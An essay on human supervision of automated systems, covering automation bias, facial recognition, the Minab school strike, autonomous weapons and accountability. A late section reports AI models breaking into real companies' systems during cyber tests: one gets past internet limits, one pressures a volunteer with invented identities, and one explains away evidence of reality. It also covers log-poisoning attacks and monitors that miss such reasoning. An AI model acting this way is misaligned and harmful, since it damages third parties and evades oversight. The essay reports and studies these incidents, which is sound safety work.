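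Two reviewers also take longer than one, and a passenger can leave the station before they finish. The British Transport Police policy allows either the system's operator or the officer on the concourse to review an alert, so one person's judgement may be enough. A force under the European rule could have the operator check the pictures first, then have the officer compare them with the passenger's face without knowing what the operator thought. That would make the second check more independent, although the officer would still know that the software had raised an alert.

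Article 14(5) would not have applied to the alert in Baltimore County even if the school had been in Europe, because the software was designed to detect guns, not identify people. But applying its principle that at least two people must separately confirm a result would have kept the police away, because the two sets of reviewers who examined the image disagreed.

### When every match is correct

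Even if matching were perfect and produced no false alerts, automation would still pose a risk by making it easy to watch everyone. The Metropolitan Police's watchlist had about 18,000 names in 2026. An officer who glanced at one photograph a second would need five hours to compare one passer-by with the whole list. Software made this comparison for about 4.6 million faces in less than ten months.

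When surveillance took a lot of labour, the police had to choose whom to watch, and most people could assume that nobody was checking who they were. No law guaranteed this anonymity, and it disappears once checking another person takes almost no work. People who expect a camera to recognise them may stay away from a protest or a meeting with a journalist, even if the camera never makes a mistake. Big Brother Watch told the BBC that live facial recognition could make London "feel like an open prison".

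Live facial recognition is getting easier to use. In a pilot in the London district of Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, police mounted cameras on street fixtures instead of bringing a special van. Staff monitored the cameras remotely and sent officers to people the system flagged. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras, that police made 173 arrests, and that the force planned to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of the year. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from a year earlier. The arrests are a benefit, since some of the people were wanted for rape and kidnap. The fall in crime is weaker evidence of a benefit, because crime in one area can fall for many other reasons.

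Some deployments are expensive. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026) reports that a six-day pilot at Holyhead cost £50,000. That is about £7 a face if the pilot covered the 7,500 faces that Biometric Update reports for that month. Staff and setup probably account for most of the cost of such a trial. Once a camera is running, scanning another thousand travellers costs very little, so its owner has a reason to leave it on.

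Supporters can answer that a machine may protect privacy better than a human watcher. A guard who searches a crowd for one wanted man has to look at everybody, and may stare at or gossip about some of them. Software can hide everyone who does not match. *Police use of facial recognition*, a Home Office guide, explains that the system immediately blurs the faces of people who are not on the watchlist and deletes their biometric data. In London in 2026, the system showed officers roughly one face in 1,600 as a possible match.

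This argument is good where people would otherwise have watched the same crowd for the same purpose. If a hospital's guards already watch its corridors for violent visitors, showing them only the alerts might reduce the number of patients they see. The argument is much less convincing for a high street, where nobody used to check each shopper against a list of 18,000 people. There, the software adds millions of identity checks and replaces no human watching unless the police also switch off the ordinary video screens.

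Deletion reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. Western Australia's information commissioner told EconoTimes that holding data very briefly "is still a collection". Deletion also depends on a rule that the operator can change or neglect, and the British inspectors found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. If a force decided to keep the templates of people who did not match, the same cameras could record where millions of people had been, without any new equipment on the street for the public to notice.

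## Why human supervision weakens in the middle levels

At levels 3 to 7 of the Edith Cowan scale, a machine does most of the work and a person stays to approve, veto or override its actions. People tend to get worse at catching mistakes as the machine makes fewer of them, so combining a machine's speed with a person's checks can be less safe than it looks.

Suppose the software at the freight depot sends the guard 20 proposals a night to lock a gate. If one in 20 is wrong, she corrects a mistake most nights and has good reason to study every picture. Engineers then improve the software until only one proposal in 2,000 is wrong. She now finds a mistake roughly once every 100 nights, after about 67 hours of checking at two minutes per proposal. With mistakes that rare, most people would start to skim.

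A guard who skims stops noticing which lorry is late, who is working in the yard and which camera has rain on its lens. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for this running knowledge of what is going on. She also loses practice at reading blurred pictures, because the software reads them for her. When the software fails, it is likely to be on a picture that anyone would find hard. She then has to take over, out of practice and with little idea of what led up to the alert, perhaps with ten seconds left to act.

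Automation bias can lead a supervisor to act on the machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

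The depot can stay as safe with less checking if the software improves. If the guard approves every proposal from the improved software without reading it, the gates lock wrongly once in 2,000 proposals. With the old software, she would have had to catch 99% of the mistakes to match that rate. Inattention matters most when a rare mistake would do great harm, or when an intruder has worked out how to cause one.

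### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as controlling drones or directing air traffic. The degree was higher if the machine did more of a stage of the task or took over a later stage. Fourteen of the experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts.

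Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
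| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance until the automation broke down, and then made it worse. Researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The evidence that automation helps when it works is much stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance when it fails. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse performance with more automation, and the result for situation awareness only just reached statistical significance. The correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect.

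Performance after a breakdown seemed to fall sharply once machines began helping to choose an action. Six of the experiments compared machines that only gather and analyse information with machines that also help to choose an action, and the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. At the depot, this is the difference between software that reports a figure on the north fence and software that proposes locking the gates, which it does from level 3. The likely explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they have to choose an action themselves. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown.

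Experiments on the acting stage give some support for keeping people involved there too. Endsley and Kaber (1999) found in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that people benefited most when a machine carried out the task for them, but only under normal conditions. When the machine failed, people who had stopped carrying out the task recovered less well. In the weapons experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target, and pilots who kept control of the final weapon release responded faster in a monitoring task than pilots whose computer did everything.

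Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does when the automation breaks down. For example, a site might handle 10,000 events, with the automation breaking down in ten of them. With less automation, the staff and the machine together might mishandle 2% of ordinary events and 20% of breakdowns. With more automation, those rates might be 1% and 50%. More automation would then prevent about 100 ordinary mistakes and add three during breakdowns. It is the better choice unless a mistake during a breakdown does more than about 33 times as much harm as an ordinary one, which is unlikely for a car park barrier but quite possible for a missile battery.

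### The dispute over expert operators

The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from control-room research. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator of a control room and did not find the effect. Both researchers had long experience of such work. Their slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list simulator studies going back to 1997.

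Jamieson and Skraaning had already objected to using such experiments to predict performance in complex work. They argued that complex systems are different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so designers should develop principles by observing real work instead of deducing them from a general model.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results were too weak to support the conclusion. Their objection is reasonable, because failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Expert operators are also scarce, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect.

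But the objection about students is also a good one. Control-room operators practise for breakdowns, while a student who learned a task an hour ago has never drilled for an emergency. If practice protects the experts, both sides could be right about the people they tested. If so, a security firm that replaces half its guards every year should expect results closer to the students'.

The two sides have since argued over what counts as an automation failure. In many experiments, the automation stops working and the participant can see that it has. Jamieson and Skraaning have used airline accidents to argue that failures in real work are more complicated. This matters for security, where a machine can keep running normally while giving a wrong answer, so nothing prompts the supervisor to take over.

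*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as also mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, but not all studies agreed. The lumberjack effect is therefore a risk to test for in each system, and its size in one system is a poor guide to its size in another.

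### Aircraft identification with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how readily people defer to a machine. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with partly or fully hidden features. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random, and varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

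Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they switched to the adviser's answer in about 46% of disagreements.

People with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch their answers after advice from an algorithm. Their probability of switching was 29%, compared with 19% among people with the least familiarity and 22% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make a guard more likely to defer to an algorithm.

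Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because half the advice was right. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone close to guessing has a good reason to defer to a well-tested adviser. After an algorithm's advice, people who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who had got none right.

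Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those figures include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

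The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and in 4.6% with one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, because a supervisor should rely more on a system that has been well tested. Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this, because the cadets answered three years after the comparison group, when AI tools were more common, and may have been more motivated.

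Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they treat as a sign of algorithm aversion, or too little trust in a machine. This figure is probably much too high. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so 45% would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The count almost certainly includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

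Neither experiment reproduces the situation of the guard who has had a hundred quiet nights. Participants had ten rounds with an adviser that was no better than chance, so they had no time to become complacent. They also could not make errors of omission, because they always gave their own answer before receiving advice. The experiments are better evidence of how people treat a new machine than of how they treat one that has been right for years.

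### A cruiser and a missile battery

Operators can cause deaths by trusting a system too little, as well as by trusting it too much. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The system did much of the sensing and processing, and people decided to fire. Requiring human approval did not protect the passengers, because the crew made the mistake.

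During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks objects in the air and helps classify them as friendly or hostile. In automatic mode, it can fire unless the crew stops it, which gives the crew a veto window. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths to a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the units customarily favoured the automated settings.

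The Patriot crews were not necessarily careless. A crew that believes a missile is coming has seconds to decide, and if the missile is real, hesitation could kill them. Their organisation had also taught them to leave the settings alone. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that senior officers are at fault if they write a procedure that requires staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

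Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the passengers on Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. A crew needs to know in which situations its system is reliable, and that takes test results for those situations and time to learn them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, and Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for a figure of 182.

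The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck it, and officials told The Washington Post (2026) that an initial inquiry also suggested an American strike. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. President Trump blamed Iran in March, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

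The target information was also out of date. American databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by about 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The role of AI is less certain, because the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October. Much of the argument concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven also picks out the unit best placed to strike and generates plans of attack. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work comparable to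 that of an earlier cell with over 2,000 support staff. This saves labour but leaves far fewer people who might notice signs of a civilian site, such as a playground.

Press reports based on unnamed sources disagree about the cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who compiled the target list over many years. They said AI was more useful against moving or unknown targets than against a fixed site already on the list. Reviewers would normally have checked the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

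By September, officials involved in the inquiry were describing a larger role for Maven. They told Bloomberg, whose investigation Torpey summarises, that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff had relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

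The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account, from three sources who spoke to CNN. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if they concern different software or different staff, but they describe different failures. Taking the absence of a warning as proof that the records are sound is an error of omission, a form of automation bias, whereas people who override warnings to save time either trust the system too little or do not care enough about what it reports.

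Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said the company has since added features that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. This suggests such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

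Anthropic's Claude works inside the platform, where Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. A supplier's supervision is evidently weak if its chief executive cannot find out how a customer used the product.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the strike was a case of approval before action. That would be little evidence that the approval worked well, because a reviewer who consults the same outdated record as the software is likely to repeat its mistake.

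The reviewers also had little time or help. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The team at US Central Command that works to limit civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the military's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. One person spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need more than 60 eight-hour days. Whatever the inquiry concludes about Maven, the reviewers could not have checked that many targets thoroughly in the time they had.

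### Remedies and their limits

Showing the supervisor the machine's reasons is a popular remedy. Slides from NASA recommend transparency because it helps people stay aware of the situation. Onnasch's team found no benefit from clearer displays in their 18 experiments, though they had too few experiments to rule one out. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Designs work better if they make people verify the machine's answer for themselves.

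In the Minab case, "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility" would have been an accurate reason for the recommendation and would have reassured a reviewer. The date of the latest confirmation, shown next to a recent photograph, would have given the reviewer something to question. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. This is promising because it checks the database against a separate source instead of reading the same database again.

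Planted test cases can keep supervisors alert and measure how much they notice. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If the depot guard handles 20 proposals a night and one in 20 is a planted error, she again has something to find on most nights, even when the software's own errors are months apart. The system must cancel each test before the gates move or a patrol sets out.

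Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains how to use planted errors to measure a checker's independence. The paper is about AI models that write and test software, but the same calculation works for a guard. Let *b* be the probability that the machine makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the probability that the checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is:

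P(escape) = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the machine and the guard tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the guard misses 10% of planted errors. If her mistakes were independent of the machine's, both would fail in 0.2% of cases. But if she misses 60% of the machine's own errors, perhaps because rain obscures the picture for both, they both fail in 1.2% of cases. In this example, the planted tests understate the rate of missed errors by a factor of 6. To calculate this factor, somebody has to search old footage for the machine's real errors.

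As with two human reviewers, the guard's check is more independent if she records her own judgement before seeing the software's, a point Ghanem also makes. Recording it first takes longer and loses some of the benefit of automation, so a manager might require it only for a random sample of cases and for any action that could injure someone.

More time helps only if the supervisor can use it to learn something new. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear. At Minab, an extra day might have changed nothing if it was spent on the same database, but ten minutes with a map could have been enough. A Patriot crew facing a real missile cannot get more time, so it has to prepare before the alarm.

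Rotating staff is easy to arrange, but the evidence for it is weaker. A change of task can relieve fatigue, which also affects guards who watch screens without any automation. However, the software's errors remain just as rare, and a guard who has just taken over knows less about the night's events than the one she replaces. Rotation would probably help more if guards alternated between supervising the software and doing the same task by hand, with an overlap at each handover.

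Regular manual practice addresses the loss of skill. For one shift a month, the depot could switch off the software's proposals, put a second guard on duty, and have staff identify people and choose responses themselves. Training should also include failures in which the machine keeps running but gives a plausible wrong answer. Onnasch's team noted earlier evidence that experiencing a failure in training changes how people use automation, but none of their 18 experiments had included such training. The experiments may therefore overstate the danger for well-trained staff. However, many sites that buy automation to cut staff will have nobody free to practise.

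## What goes wrong when no human can intervene in time

Planted tests and regular practice help a supervisor only if she has time to act on what she notices. She cannot step in at level 8 or above on the Edith Cowan scale, and at levels 6 and 7 a fast machine may do most of its damage before she can override it.

### Damage before a person regains control

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, judges an autonomous system by its damage potential, which is the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person can correct it. A failure is any behaviour the operator did not intend, whether the cause is a bug, an enemy or an unfamiliar situation. A weapon that fails rarely, and no more often than a person would, can still be dangerous if each failure goes on for hours.

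For a system that repeats the same action, the idea comes down to four quantities:

Damage = actions per minute × harm per action × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

Scharre gives no formula, and his list of factors also includes how much ammunition a weapon carries and how far it can travel.

Suppose software protects a hospital's network by locking any account that shows suspicious activity. After a faulty update, it misclassifies the night shift's ordinary logins as an attack and locks 10 accounts a minute. With each lockout, a nurse or doctor loses 15 minutes of work. The technician on duty notices after 20 minutes and needs another 10 to switch the software off. The table shows the damage and how much one change to the system would have reduced it.

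| Change | Accounts locked | Hours of work lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 75 |
| The software locks only 5 accounts a minute | 150 | 37.5 |
| Staff can unlock an account in 3 minutes | 300 | 15 |
| The technician notices after 2 minutes | 120 | 30 |
| Switching off takes 1 minute | 210 | 52.5 |
| The software needs approval after 40 lockouts | 40 | 10 |

The limit of 40 caps how many accounts the software can lock by mistake, even if the technician is asleep. But in a real attack on 200 accounts, the software would lock 40 and leave the other 160 unlocked until she responded.

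The formula is a poor guide when a single action is disastrous, as when a weapon's first shot brings down an airliner.

Even trained staff who are watching a system can take a long time to notice what is wrong, because they may see an alarm without understanding it. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had reacted. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A repair tag hid the first valve's indicator light, and the second valve's light had failed.

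Scharre also compares four weapons that could use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. Suppose the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | Freedom to search | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes of flight, with a narrow view | It hits one target, and the crew can stop firing |
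| Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on a radar | Over two and a half hours across a wide area | It hits one target, but the crew may be unable to recall others in the air |
| Reusable drone that needs approval for each target (hypothetical) | A wide area | A person can refuse the next target |
| Reusable drone that selects its own targets (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours, perhaps over thousands of miles | It runs out of missiles |

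He concludes that autonomous weapons inherently have a higher damage potential. This is true when the weapons are otherwise the same, but designers can change their other features. An autonomous drone with one missile and 20 minutes of fuel could do less damage than a crewed bomber working from an outdated target list.

A higher damage potential also doesn't always mean more harm on average. Suppose the self-directed drone fails a tenth as often as the supervised one, but hits six wrong targets in each failure instead of one. Over many missions, it would hit 40% fewer wrong targets. But its worst mission would be six times as bad, which matters a great deal if six mistaken strikes could start a war and one could not.

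### Four routes to failure

**Situations outside the design.** Engineers cannot test a complex system in every situation it will meet. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. Scharre cites a retired general's 2007 remarks on CNN for this account. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it.

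More testing reduces such surprises but doesn't eliminate them. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code for rigorously tested software. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most might never cause a problem, but nobody can identify in advance all the ones that will.

Software that learns from examples can also fail in ways people do not expect. In one experiment that Scharre describes, image-recognition programs identified animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence in pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines. A guard might expect the depot's software to confuse a large dog with a crouching man, but not to detect a man in static. A strict confidence threshold would not prevent that error.

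**Deliberate deception.** An adversary can create the unfamiliar situation on purpose. Scharre distinguishes between breaking into a system, feeding it false data, and exploiting its predictable behaviour. A thief could do the last of these at the depot by having a friend shake the south fence, so that every patrol drone flies there while he climbs the north one.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports that researchers at the security company Tenable showed how an attacker could mislead an AI assistant by planting text in the computer activity logs it reads. Google has since fixed the weakness, and the demonstration doesn't show that criminals had used it. But any program that investigates intruders faces the same problem, because it has to read what they leave behind.

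Identical machines share the same faults, so they can easily fail together, as all eight F-22s did. People doing the same job usually make different mistakes, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same one at the same time.

The average number of failures can hide the danger of a fault that many weapons share. Imagine 1,000 armed drones that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If they fail independently, about 10 fail each night, and a commander can plan for that. If one shared fault causes every failure, all 1,000 fail together on about one night in 100, and none fail on the other nights. The average is 10 a night in both cases. An army could reduce the risk by buying drones with different software, or by installing each update on a few drones first, but then it would have several versions to test and maintain.

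Scharre uses a hypothetical example to illustrate the risk from opposing systems that react to each other. A Harpy drone cannot return once launched, so launching one is already a decision to use force. But a reusable drone can patrol a tense border before any fighting begins, and if it selects its own targets, its software could start the fighting.

The danger grows if both sides use drones that act on preset rules. Suppose each drone is programmed to move closer when a rival tracks it with radar, aim when the rival moves closer, and fire when the rival aims. If each step takes two seconds, the drones could go from a routine patrol to an exchange of fire in well under half a minute. Both would have followed their rules correctly, so testing either drone alone would have revealed no fault. This scenario is hypothetical, and its plausibility depends on how governments write the rules.

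A test in July 2026 gives limited evidence that separate AI systems can influence one another without anyone planning it. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an agent that left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These agents were cooperating, so the case is weak evidence about whether rival agents would escalate.

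### AI models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered the computer systems of real organisations during cyber security tests. In these tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of information from a practice network.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases involving its Claude models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look.

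The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library while stating that everything around it was simulated. An unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic first concluded that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend). In September it revised that view after a longer investigation, which also covered a fourth incident. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.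 Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Experiments make the revised conclusion more convincing. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, it generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint also looked less reliable, since it continued the attack in most re-runs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Those rates may not apply to real systems, because the newer models correctly said they were in a simulation.

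Detection was the slowest part of the response. Individual runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but Anthropic didn't find the first three incidents until late July, although the earliest of these dated from April. It found the fourth, from January, in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by July had not noticed anything either. These systems nominally had an override, since staff could stop a run, but nobody was monitoring them in a way that would have led anyone to use it.

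Automated monitoring can shorten this delay, but it can also repeat the model's mistake. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

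Mistakes by one supplier, Irregular, affected models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during another misconfigured Irregular test.

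Google concluded that "the model acted appropriately", because Gemini took no information and apparently identified that it was in the wrong systems. Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini had still broken into those systems, and Google should find out why the model had not checked its targets first.

Not every case results from a set-up error. OpenAI had limited its models' internet access during a test, but an agent got past the restriction by itself, according to Reuters. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the agent then broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, to meet the goals of its test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident".

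In the British test, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It ran one challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, though it took part in only 43 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they don't count as 19 independent signs of how often models misbehave. In the worst case, the agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused.

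AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

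### Responsibility for an act nobody chose

No one at Anthropic decided that Claude should attack a particular company, and a commander who launches a Harpy does not choose which radar it destroys. The philosopher Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. In Ghanem's summary, people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and control over a learning system passes gradually from its designer to its training.

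*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the debate that followed. Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons, and some writers believe nobody can close the gap. Others have looked for different kinds of responsibility, such as a duty to put things right afterwards. The paper adds a proof that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions, which applies only to systems that meet those conditions.

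The most practical reply is that somebody set the level of autonomy. A depot owner who chooses level 10 has decided that no guard will be able to release an innocent person trapped behind the gates. When the system traps the electrician, the owner is still to blame, even though the software made the choice. Scharre takes the same view of commanders, who must make sure an attack is lawful before they release an autonomous weapon and remain responsible for the consequences.

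According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also affirmed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, proposes making this an engineering requirement, so that a person is legally accountable for a system at every moment, including during fast operations. It also proposes that the system log its inputs, actions and results. Without these logs, investigators may be unable to establish who set the level of autonomy or what the machine did.

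This reply works well for compensation and repair, but less well for criminal guilt. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a machine cannot form criminal intent, and that a commander who authorised it hours earlier can deny knowing what it would do. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes he should have known about. But a system that acts at machine speed may cause harm before he has any warning.

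One answer is to hold the state responsible instead. The legal scholar Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states answer for the harm their autonomous weapons do even if no individual is guilty. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) drafts treaty language to similar effect for cyber weapons. A state that authorises such a system would be responsible for the harm the system does within the terms of its authorisation, whether or not a person made the targeting decision. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the system met a set standard of human control and that it had acted outside its programmed limits. That exception is too generous, because victims need protection from systems that exceed their limits.

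It may sometimes be right that nobody is criminally liable. If a commander tested a weapon properly, confined it to a seemingly empty stretch of sea and still hit a hidden fishing boat, a court might reasonably rule it an accident. But people may take less care when they don't expect to answer for the result. Ghanem argues that expecting to be held responsible makes designers more careful before anything goes wrong, so an inquiry and a large bill for the state or the owner would still be useful when nobody goes to prison.

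Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations contribute to one failure. Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike. After its own incidents, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic's approach is safer because a fault involving two companies gets fixed if either of them takes full responsibility for it.

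### When more autonomy means less harm

One of the same incidents provides the best evidence that a machine's speed can prevent harm. The software library's own security system removed Mythos 5's harmful package after about an hour, before anyone at Anthropic knew the package existed. By then 15 systems had run it. At that rate, about 360 would have run it if a reviewer had taken a day to respond. The removal was also a good task to automate because a mistake would have done little harm, and staff could have reversed it by restoring the package.

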